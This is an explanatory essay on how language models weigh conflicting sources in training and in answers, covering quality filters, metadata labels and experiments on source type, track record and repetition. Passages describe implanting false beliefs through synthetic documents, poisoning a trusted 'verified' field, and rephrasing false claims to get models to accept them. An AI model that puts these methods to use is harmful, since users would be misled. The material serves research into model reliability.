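When sources disagree, training on weighted documents averages their testimony, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies odds. If documents with a total weight of 3 call a product harmful and documents with a total weight of 1 call it harmless, a model that minimised the loss perfectly would complete "the product is" with "harmful" 75% of the time. Suppose a reader has three independent reports, two of harm and one against it, all equally weighted and each with a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who initially put the probability of harm at 50% should raise it to 80%, but the perfectly trained model would produce "harmful" only 67% of the time.

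If only one document mentions the product, its weight cancels out of the calculation, and the ideal model would repeat the claim with full confidence whether the weight was 1 or 0.1. Real training stops well short of that ideal, so a low weight does make the model less likely to remember the claim. But weights work best on disputed subjects, and the model may still learn a falsehood about an obscure subject if no other document covers it.

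### What quality filters measure

Most developers filter training data for quality, but few of the usual measures relate to truth. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists readability, punctuation, sentence length, the ratio of symbols to words, and perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Developers also train small classifiers to separate good examples, such as Wikipedia pages, from bad ones, such as spam. These classifiers can discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

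*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) compared scores from a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with ratings of news outlets' factual reliability. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable outlets, with no statistically significant difference. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, it gave higher scores to non-fiction and long fiction than to poetry and plays.

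Newer filters select pages for educational value. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web pages, its developers had a language model score sample pages from 0 to 5 and trained a much smaller classifier to predict the scores, because running a large model over the whole web would cost too much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this classifier and two similar ones. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At the usual cut-off of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

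These figures are approximate because the rewriting model may have improved some of the content as well as the style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to score 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting changed the classifier's score most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

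Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a classifier selects. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

p(good) / [p(good) + p(web)]

where p(good) is the probability of finding that page in the trusted collection and p(web) the probability of finding it in an ordinary crawl of the web. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike the ordinary web, even if it is not very typical of the trusted collection. In their experiments, strict filtering usually improved models' answers to school science questions, yet several of the models became worse at predicting the trusted collection itself.

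Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of data quality, which is whether training on the data helps a model even with messy text. Cleaner data should pass because it is easier to learn from. The classifiers' selections failed, and the researchers conclude that the classifiers' scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject.

Style is some evidence of reliability, since careful publishers tend to employ careful writers, but anyone with a language model can now imitate it easily. Filtering is also irreversible, so a true statement in a badly spelled forum post is lost along with the rest of the page.

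### Source labels, from CTRL to metadata conditioning

A page can stay in the training data with a label that records where it came from. This method goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model that Keskar and colleagues trained on text with codes for features such as its domain or date. The codes were meant to let users get a particular kind of text by putting a code in front of a request. Allen-Zhu and Li later found, in experiments with artificial data, that a special marker on credible documents could help a model learn, and suggested that web addresses might do the same.

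Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web pages with each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They calculated the loss on the text alone, and left the domains out of the final 10% of training so that the model would also work on prompts without them. A model trained with domains throughout scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions when the prompts had none, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without them.

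With the final phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% over ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues describe this as using 33% less data. The reduction is large even though the scores differ by only one percentage point, because scores rise slowly as data is added. Each result comes from one training run.

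Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on a model of similar size. They used full web addresses and left the label off a tenth of the documents throughout training, so they needed no separate final phase. The model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Topic labels and quality scores did not help, and adding a quality score to the address removed the benefit of the address. A model trained on Gao and colleagues' schedule, which ends with a label-free phase, did no better than an ordinary one. They suggest that differences in the data, model and testing software may explain this.

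The gain from addresses appeared only when each test question followed five worked examples. Without the examples, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about quality scores in a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*. The earlier scores were whole numbers, and because FineWeb-Edu discards anything below 3, the labels had only three possible values. *Beyond URLs* added a decimal place and replaced a fixed list of topics with free-form descriptions written by a language model.

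| Label in front of each document | Average over nine tests | Tokens needed to match 100 billion without labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 100 billion |
| Web address | 47.7% | 60 billion |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6% | No saving |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3% | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7% | No saving |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% | 80 billion |

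Quality scores can therefore speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. Finer topic labels helped too, so this does not show that the model benefits from information about which pages are good. Even five blank tokens, identical for every document, raised the average to 47.1%. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also note that the last part of a web address often summarises the page, which makes the text after it easier to predict.

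Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation of why worked examples are needed. They invented 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and trained models on strings of symbols from all of them. Labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and measured how often it finished the string grammatically.

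| Choices revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

A model that can identify the grammar from a label gains less from learning to recognise it from the first few symbols. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by looking for information about the grammar in the models' internal activity. After five symbols, they found almost none in the models trained with three or five labels. After longer openings, they found at least as much in these models as in the model trained without labels, and in some they found more. The early deficit appeared even though half of the training strings had no labels.

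A few words of natural language reveal more than these strings do, and Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw no such collapse on short questions. The risk still matters for source labels because people often ask models short questions that don't hint at the kind of source they want.

### Learning faster and believing reliable sources

None of these four studies of labels in pretraining tested what happens when a good source and a bad one contradict each other. A model could learn twice as fast from labelled text and still treat every source as equally reliable. Gao and colleagues also replaced the web addresses with meaningless codes, one per site, and found that the benefit remained. They conclude that the labels help mainly by marking which documents belong together. A model can learn this grouping without any information about a site's reputation.

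In principle, labels should make a model better at predicting the text of an unreliable site, including its falsehoods, when it sees that site's address. Gao and colleagues found that putting an address before a question affected their model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This helps a user who adds the right address, but without one the model has to infer what kind of page the question belongs to.

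Khalifa and colleagues introduced source-aware training in 2024. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues describe it as a short extra stage after pretraining that attaches an identifier to each document, so that the model can later cite the documents it learned from. A citation lets a reader check the source, but the model may be just as likely to repeat a bad source as a good one.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on belief. The researchers replaced the names of most of 4,000 famous people with random strings. They then trained a model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions with answers, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and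 definitions with the other never did.

In a second stage, the model read new definitions with the same tags but no questions. When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags meant nothing before the experiment, so the model must have learned from the first stage which source to learn from in the second. The effect was small but persisted across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

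In another version, the tags were right only 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more readily than true ones from the mostly unreliable source, even though the answers in its training data showed which definitions were true. Langlois and Seignobos warned historians against relying on a source's general reliability in this way.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a tag the model had never seen. When asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better with the unknown tag than with the reliable one. They can't explain this result, which leaves open whether the model had learned to trust the good source or only to discount the bad one. They also acknowledge that they used toy data and have no settled explanation of the effect.

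*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with more natural labels. GPT-3 was trained on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about each one. For 40 of the chatbots, other training text showed which outlet was right. When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots, compared with 60% when neither outlet had the better record. The test recorded which description the model repeated but did not measure its confidence. Early attempts to get models to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

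In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Formality is Favored*, using conflicting biographies of invented people. They attributed the biographies to two sets of made-up newspapers and varied how often other texts supported each set. The model came to prefer the newspapers that agreed with the majority. A model could therefore learn to trust a source that repeats a popular error, and the majority could consist of copies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention conspiracy theories as one such danger.

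Li and colleagues also found that the model already had preferences from pretraining. When a newspaper-style biography contradicted a novel-style one, the model favoured the newspaper version 64% of the time, and it favoured correct spelling over bad spelling 60% of the time. The preference for newspaper style over social media grew with model size. Li and colleagues suggest that formal texts agreed with other texts more often in pretraining. If so, a model learns some of the stylistic bias that quality filters have.

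A study with a larger model casts doubt on how much naming a source matters in realistic documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made a 70-billion-parameter model believe false facts by training it on 40,000 invented documents per fact. They then rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, fictional ones or none. The model believed the facts about equally in each case. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, but that changed much more of the text than swapping names did. Whether the documents stated the fact clearly and agreed with one another mattered much more.

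These findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples in which one tag proved right and the other wrong. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, all the documents supported the same falsehood, so the training never showed one institution to be more reliable than another. Their result suggests that a prestigious name has little effect without a visible track record, but it does not show that a model would ignore such a record.

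### Documents marked as false

A developer can also label the claim itself instead of its source. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned four small models on 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science. Each claim came with a label marking it as false and a correction based on fact-checkers' work. These examples made up 5% of the training data, and the rest were ordinary questions with true answers.

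The models' average rejection rate for new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Their score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. When Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims, it rejected 84% of new false health claims and 65% of new false claims about politics and science, so part of what it had learned applied to other subjects. Raising the share of marked falsehoods to 20% increased rejection further but lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge by about three points.

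All the claims in the rejection test were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse legitimate questions, but did not measure how often theirs rejected true claims. They also combined the marker with a correction, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the marker alone.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as the tags in their definitions, which is closer to a bare marker. When asked who a name stood for, the model's answers showed that it had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" ones. Its answers to questions about that person's life, such as where they had lived, showed no such difference.

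Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can learn to trust a label if it sees enough examples. They wanted a model that would accept any statement placed in a special "facts" field, so they generated thousands of false facts and hundreds of documents supporting each one, and trained the model on these documents with the relevant fact in the field before each. On simple questions about false facts it had never seen, the original model treated the facts as its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The belief was weaker when users argued back.

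The experiment used labels to teach falsehoods for safety tests, but the same mechanism could also teach truths. A developer might train a model to treat text in a "verified" field as true. An attacker who gained write access to that field could then make the model treat almost any claim as true.

### The herbal product as training data

Suppose a developer uses rules from the three traditions to set training weights for the seven documents about the herbal product. Two of the three news sites reprint the doctor's post word for word, and the third rewords it. The maker's statement denies any harm, but it also gives the correct amount of the active ingredient in each capsule, which no other document mentions.

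The developer converts the intelligence letter grades into weights: 0.8 for B, 0.3 for D and, for lack of a better value, 0.5 for F, which marks a source that cannot be judged. Under the GRADE-like weights, the registry gets 0.7 for moderate certainty, assuming that its analysis accounted for earlier illness. The trial and the doctor's post get 0.1 for very low certainty, and the documents that a GRADE reviewer would exclude get 0. The last two columns deal only with copies: software removes exact duplicates, and the historians' rule removes everything that derives from the doctor's post.

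| Document | No weights | Source letter | GRADE-like level | Software | Historians' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Doctor's post | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two exact reprints | 1 each | 0.8 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded article | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maker's trial | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maker's statement | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of weight on the side of harm** | 71% | 86% | 89% | 60% | 50% |
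| **Share held by the post and its copies** | 57% | 67% | 11% | 40% | 25% |

The letter grades reduce the maker's influence but make the copying problem worse, because the copies again get better grades than the original. The doctor's post and its copies now hold two thirds of the weight. If the developer had given F a weight of 0, only the original post would have been removed, not its copies.

The letter also applies to the maker's whole statement, including the sentence about the active ingredient. Since no other document contradicts that sentence, the model might still learn it, but more slowly. A filter that dropped every source below C would remove the sentence entirely.

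The GRADE-like weights remove the copies, but they also remove the evidence about the ingredient, because the amount in a capsule is not an estimate of a treatment's effect. They also put 78% of the weight on the registry. If the people in the registry had been taking counterfeit pills, the remaining 22% could do little to correct the error.

Software that removes exact duplicates leaves the reworded article in place, so the doctor's three patients still count twice. The software may also keep one of the reprints and delete the original, losing any record of who made the observation. The historians' rule avoids both problems if someone has traced the article to the post. But if the site's editor had called the hospital and printed its reply, removing the whole article would also remove new evidence.

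Tracing the copies leaves the two sides with equal weight, though no historian would treat the registry and a press statement as equals. Combining the historians' rule with the letters gives 68% for harm. Adding the GRADE-like weights would raise that to 95%, but it would count the maker's interest twice, since that interest lowered both the trial's letter and its GRADE level. None of these percentages is the probability that the product causes harm, because they depend on numbers the developer made up and because even perfect weights would average the documents, whereas a careful reader would combine them.

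Some of the losses come from giving each document a single weight. The training loss is a sum over tokens, so a developer could weight each sentence separately, much as Langlois and Seignobos wanted historians to judge each statement. The denial could get a weight near 0 and the sentence about the ingredient a weight near 1. But a person or program would have to judge billions of sentences.

The developer could instead keep all seven documents and label each one with its letter, its level of evidence and any document it copies. The model would still have to learn what a D means from many cases in which other evidence showed whether D sources were right. Even then, if it behaved like the model in the 95% experiment, it would tend to discount the maker's correct figure for the active ingredient along with the denial.

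## How models use source type, track record and repetition when sources conflict

The search system can show a model the name of each source it reads while answering, so the model needs no special training to see where documents come from. Researchers can change only a source's name, its track record or the number of copies, and check whether the answer changes. Two large-scale studies did this in 2026. Schuster and colleagues varied source type and repetition, and Zhang and colleagues varied the sources' track records and independence.

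### Government above newspapers above individuals

Schuster and colleagues wrote 7,440 conflicts about 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events. In one, two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, and the model has to choose between the dates. Using tables removes differences in style, and because Kim is fictional, no model can have learned her birthday in training. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

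Many models favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so simply counting their choices would be misleading. The study instead measures how far the answer moves when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

P(A) is the model's probability for answer A divided by its total probability for A and B. Suppose a model gives one date 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues showed the model each conflict in both orders and averaged this preference over all the conflicts.

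Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Eleven of the 13 ranked government and newspapers above named people and social media users, and a vote across all the rankings put government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the same figures as article ID numbers, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a big number. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

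This ranking resembles the one that Thurén and Olden-Jørgensen gave historians, and GRADE also sets its starting level by the type of study. But GRADE reviewers then look for reasons to raise or lower that level, and the tables gave the models no such reasons. The models may also have preferred government sources partly for their expertise. Schuster and colleagues matched the agencies to the subject, so a civil registry supplied facts about people, and a registry should be more reliable than a newspaper on a date of birth.

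A model's stated preference between sources is an imperfect guide to its behaviour. The researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with how the models behaved. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

Real sources have similar effects. Khan et al. (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models' preferences among sources can outweigh the content and persist even when the models are told to avoid them. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a claimed source changes the weight of a message even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim. Anyone can therefore give a message more weight by adding the name of a source the model trusts. The words "Civil Registry" above a table don't show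 that the registry produced it, just as Cleopatra's name on the forged letters that Vrain-Lucas sold didn't show that she wrote them.

### Saying it twice

Historians count a statement and its copies as one source, and the intelligence code gives its best number only to claims that independent sources confirm. To test whether models follow either rule, Schuster and colleagues had social media users contradict a government agency in three ways.

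| What the model reads against the agency | Average shift towards the users' claim | Claim the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points | The users' |
| One table that names both users as its sources | 6.2 points | The agency's |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | The user's |

Seeing the text twice influenced the models much more than the number of people behind it. Attributing one table to two users moved the models by 6 points, while showing a single user's table twice moved them by 30. Some shift towards two users may be justified, although Langlois and Seignobos would suspect copying if two strangers gave identical details on every point, but no shift is justified when one user's table is repeated. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither claim had a source, so the source labels still had some influence.

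Other experiments find more variation between models. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of false claims about invented people when three identical reports came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one outlet. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the variety of outlets. In the study by Schuster and colleagues, however, a repeated table from a single user was enough to sway the same model. The tasks differ, since one asks whether a claim is true and the other forces a choice between two claims. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) showed four small models a simulated news feed and found four different patterns. Gemma-3-4b rated repeated claims as more true, while GPT-5-nano did not.

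Telling a model that the reports are copies does not reliably help. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many false claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of them to accepting none, but it had accepted 64% after a single report with no note. If three copies are worth one report, the note should have brought it back to roughly 64%. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. Without a note, it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings, so an attacker could get false claims accepted by rephrasing them.

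### Training away the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues first told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model went back to its original ranking.

They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models. The method uses two versions of it: a "teacher", whose parameters stay fixed, and a "student", which learns. The teacher reads each conflict without repetition. The student reads it both ways, and training adjusts the student to make this loss small:

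L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term trains the student to answer a conflict that contains a repeated table as the teacher would without the repeat. The smaller term keeps the student from losing the teacher's preferences among sources.

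The researchers trained the student on conflicts about 12 entities, with newspapers and named people as the sources. They tested it on conflicts about the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, and added a prompt to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
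| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first case and 78.3% in the second, and the student kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. These results combine training with a prompt, so they can't be attributed to the training alone. In the second row, repetition shifted the original model about ten times as much as the difference between a government agency and an anonymous user did.

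The training has two drawbacks. It preserves the teacher's ranking, good or bad. It also made the student treat two users with separate tables more like two users who share one, which is right if one user copied the other but wrong if each checked the fact. Schuster and colleagues concede that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked as well in their simple set-up. They argue that real search results are harder to deduplicate, and that removing duplicates without considering their sources would be a mistake.

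### Recognising the better record and acting on it

A source's type is a rough substitute for how often the source has been right, which the letter in the intelligence code is supposed to record. Zhang and colleagues gave models that track record directly. They built 500 fictional scenarios, each a dispute over, for example, whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet, and asked 13 models 48 questions about each. Every question started a fresh conversation, so a model never saw its earlier answers.

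In the swap test, one observer reports the upper cabinet (A) and another reports the lower cabinet (B). One of them has been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers then exchange the two records and change nothing else:

swap effect = P(chooses B, B's observer has the better record) − P(chooses B, A's observer has the better record)

A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. Each model also answers a separate question about which observer has the better record. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

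| Model | Recognised the better record | Swap effect | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always recognised which source had the better track record, but its choices did not change when the records were swapped. This is like an intelligence officer grading each source's reliability correctly and then ignoring the grades. GPT-6 Sol always recognised the better record, and it reversed every choice when the records were swapped.

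Failure to notice the records cannot explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer in both versions, its swap effect was still only 0.7 points. But identifying the better record is an easy test. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never identified the records as equal, and in a related test it recovered both observers' exact scores only 54.5% of the time.

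Differences in reasoning settings may account for part of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models but ran the commercial models on their providers' own settings, which may have let some of them reason before answering. A model that first writes down which observer has been right more often can use that fact more easily.

In the swap test, the model is given each source's reliability, but with real news outlets it also has to estimate that reliability itself. Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet before deciding how far to change an answer. The models' ratings correlated with outside ratings at 0.41. The size of the change correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but at only 0.09 with the outside ones. The models did act on their own ratings to some extent, and much of the problem was that those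 ratings were often wrong. Bigger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at taking reliability into account.

Models can detect other cues, too, without acting on them. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) studied conflicts that arise because facts change over time. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict, while larger ones detected it but did not act on their own judgement of whether the fact was the kind that changes.

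### Independent reports and repeated ones

The last column of the table above shows how sensitive models were to whether two reports rested on separate original records or a single shared one. The historians' rule on copies and the best number in the intelligence code both depend on this distinction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were very sensitive to it, but GPT-6 Sol, which made the most use of track records, seems to have ignored it.

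A second test by Zhang and colleagues gives a different result. It starts with one messenger who passes on one record, then adds reports step by step. The figures show how many points each step moved the models' choices, with a minus sign for a move in the opposite direction.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The messenger repeats the record | 17.3 | 2.7 | −23.0 |
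| The repeat comes from a second messenger instead | 9.7 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| The second messenger passes on a separate record | 27.0 | 75.0 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.4 behaved most like a historian, because it shifted very little in response to copies and a great deal in response to a separate record. GPT-6 Sol also responded to a separate record. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted as far for two steps that added no evidence (17.3 and 9.7 points) as it did for the one step that added evidence.

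Bayes' rule may explain why GPT-6 Sol scored so low in the other test. In that test, both observers had been right either seven times out of eight or four times out of eight. On a question with two possible answers, a report from someone who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence, and adding a second such report doesn't help even if the two are independent. A report from someone who is right seven times out of eight has a ratio of 7, which may settle the choice without a second report. Independence can therefore make little difference to the choices of a model that follows track records closely in this design. GPT-6 Sol's choices did depend almost entirely on which kind of observer was reporting, with an effect of 94 points.

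The same reasoning counts against Claude Opus 4.7, whose sensitivity to independence was about 38 points higher when both observers had been right only half the time. Eight cases are a small sample, though, so an observer who got four right may still be more accurate than chance, and it is defensible to give some weight to agreement between two such observers.

In some versions of a scenario, a photograph showed only the first part of the binder's tag, so the evidence could have been about a different binder. This cue affects information credibility, which the code rates with a number, and a GRADE reviewer might call it indirectness. It changed no model's choices by more than about 15 points, far less than track record or independence changed those of the most responsive models. A partial tag may have been only a mild defect, because the photograph still showed the reported state clearly.

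Timing is easier to judge. In these scenarios, a trusted record gives the object's state at 10:00, and the question concerns 14:00. A later report that describes the object at 12:00 may contain new information, while one that describes it at 08:00 is out of date even if it arrives last. Historians make the same check when they ask whether two statements concern the same moment. GPT-6 Sol separated the two cases almost perfectly, with an effect of 99.8 points, and the order of the paragraphs did not affect its choices. The time of the event shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 52 points, but moving a paragraph also shifted them by 44, although a paragraph's position carries no weight in any of the three traditions.

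### Restating the facts and adding a rule

If a model recognises the better record and ignores it, a different presentation of the same evidence might help. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question, and tested each version on all 500 scenarios:

- irrelevant text of about the same length as the structured record below
- the relevant facts about sources, records, evidence and times, restated in a paragraph
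- the same facts as a structured record, sorted by source and evidence
- the structured record followed by a weighting principle.

Under the principle, the model was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports rest on independent evidence, and when the events occurred. Repeated reports from the same evidence were not to count as independent confirmation, and the order of the text was not to decide the answer. This is in effect a short summary of what historians and intelligence officers look for. The principle did not include an answer or specify how much weight each factor deserves.

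| Swap effect | Original | Irrelevant text | Restated facts | Structured record | Record and principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

In the two larger models, restating the facts made track records matter, and sorting the facts into a record added little or nothing. Adding the principle then raised the swap effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points. The irrelevant text rules out a longer prompt as the cause of these gains, and the comparison between paragraph and record rules out tidier formatting.

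The control with irrelevant text also kept the researchers from crediting the restated facts with the whole improvement. In this experiment, moving a paragraph shifted the original Qwen3.5-27B by 42 points. The restated facts cut that shift to 7 points, but irrelevant text alone cut it to 16.

The principle also had the side effects of making both larger models about 19 points more sensitive to independence and Qwen3.5-27B 12 points less sensitive to the time of the event. When a trusted record settled the dispute, all three models were right every time with every version of the text.

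The smaller model never began to use track records, and Zhang and colleagues do not identify a cause. It recognised the better observer 87% of the time on the core scenarios, so it had not simply missed the information. The principle raised its sensitivity to a separate record from 36 to 58 points. It apparently followed the advice about independence but not the advice about reliability.

Model size cannot be the whole explanation. In a related test, the researchers added each observer's exact score to the prompt. This brought the swap effect of the two larger models above to more than 20 points, but Qwen3.8-27B, which is the same size and newer, stayed at 0. Perhaps some models can compare two records when asked to, but don't do so when the comparison is only a step toward answering another question. Letting the models reason in writing before they answer would be a simple test of this.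 The experiment also included only one small model, so the result may be peculiar to that model.

### Which weighting would have been right

Both studies measure how far a model moves, but not how far it should have moved. Schuster and colleagues invented both sides of every conflict, so a 20-point preference can't be checked against a true date of birth. They also argue that no perfect ranking of sources exists independent of context. They cite a 1951 study which found that Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although he was an individual and *Pravda* an institution.

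The swap test comes closer to having a right answer. All else being equal, a report from someone who is right seven times out of eight should outweigh one from someone who is right half the time, so GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal looks better than no reversal. But the photographs and logs in this test only partly identified their object, and a cautious reader might stay with the trusted record from 10:00. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer for these questions. The forced choice also doesn't show how confident the choice was, so a model that leans 51% towards the better observer and one that is 99% sure would both score 100.

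Researchers need a problem with an exact solution to judge the size of a shift. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built one in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. A claim is either true or false, and two sources send three reports each about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source share some errors, and the researchers set how many. They told the model all the numbers, so Bayes' rule gives one correct probability for every set of reports.

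They then tested the common advice to count each source only once. The table's second column shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth, measured in independent reports. The other columns show how the advice changed two models' average squared error, with a plus sign meaning the answers got worse.

| Correlation between one source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
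|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | +0.023 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | +0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.030 |

The historians' rule on copies is right in the bottom row, where the reports are pure copies, but it discards evidence in every other row. Without advice to follow the rule, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. With the advice, they followed the rule and their answers got worse. Without the advice, Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, so the advice helped it when the reports overlapped heavily. Whether to tell a model to discount repetition therefore depends on how the model already treats repetition and how much the reports overlap.

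These are newer versions than any in the other two studies, and the result suggests that the best recent models can weigh dependent reports correctly when given the numbers. Opus and Sol also reasoned before answering, whereas Haiku had reasoning turned off. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of figures, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. No reader could reliably work out an exact figure from a verbal description, and Opus still gave agreeing reports roughly the right weight (1.86, where 1.70 was correct).

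Web pages do not come with such numbers, and they contain things that all three studies left out, such as invented statistics that make a weak source look careful. Suppose the hospital doctor had described the three patients who took the herbal product in three separate posts. Any habit of the doctor's, such as asking leading questions, could affect all three posts, but each post would add a patient. Together they would be stronger evidence than one report and weaker evidence than three independent ones, and the model could not tell from the posts where in that range they fall. If the user had told the model to count each source once, it would ignore two of the patients.

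## Whether models check the content of what a source says

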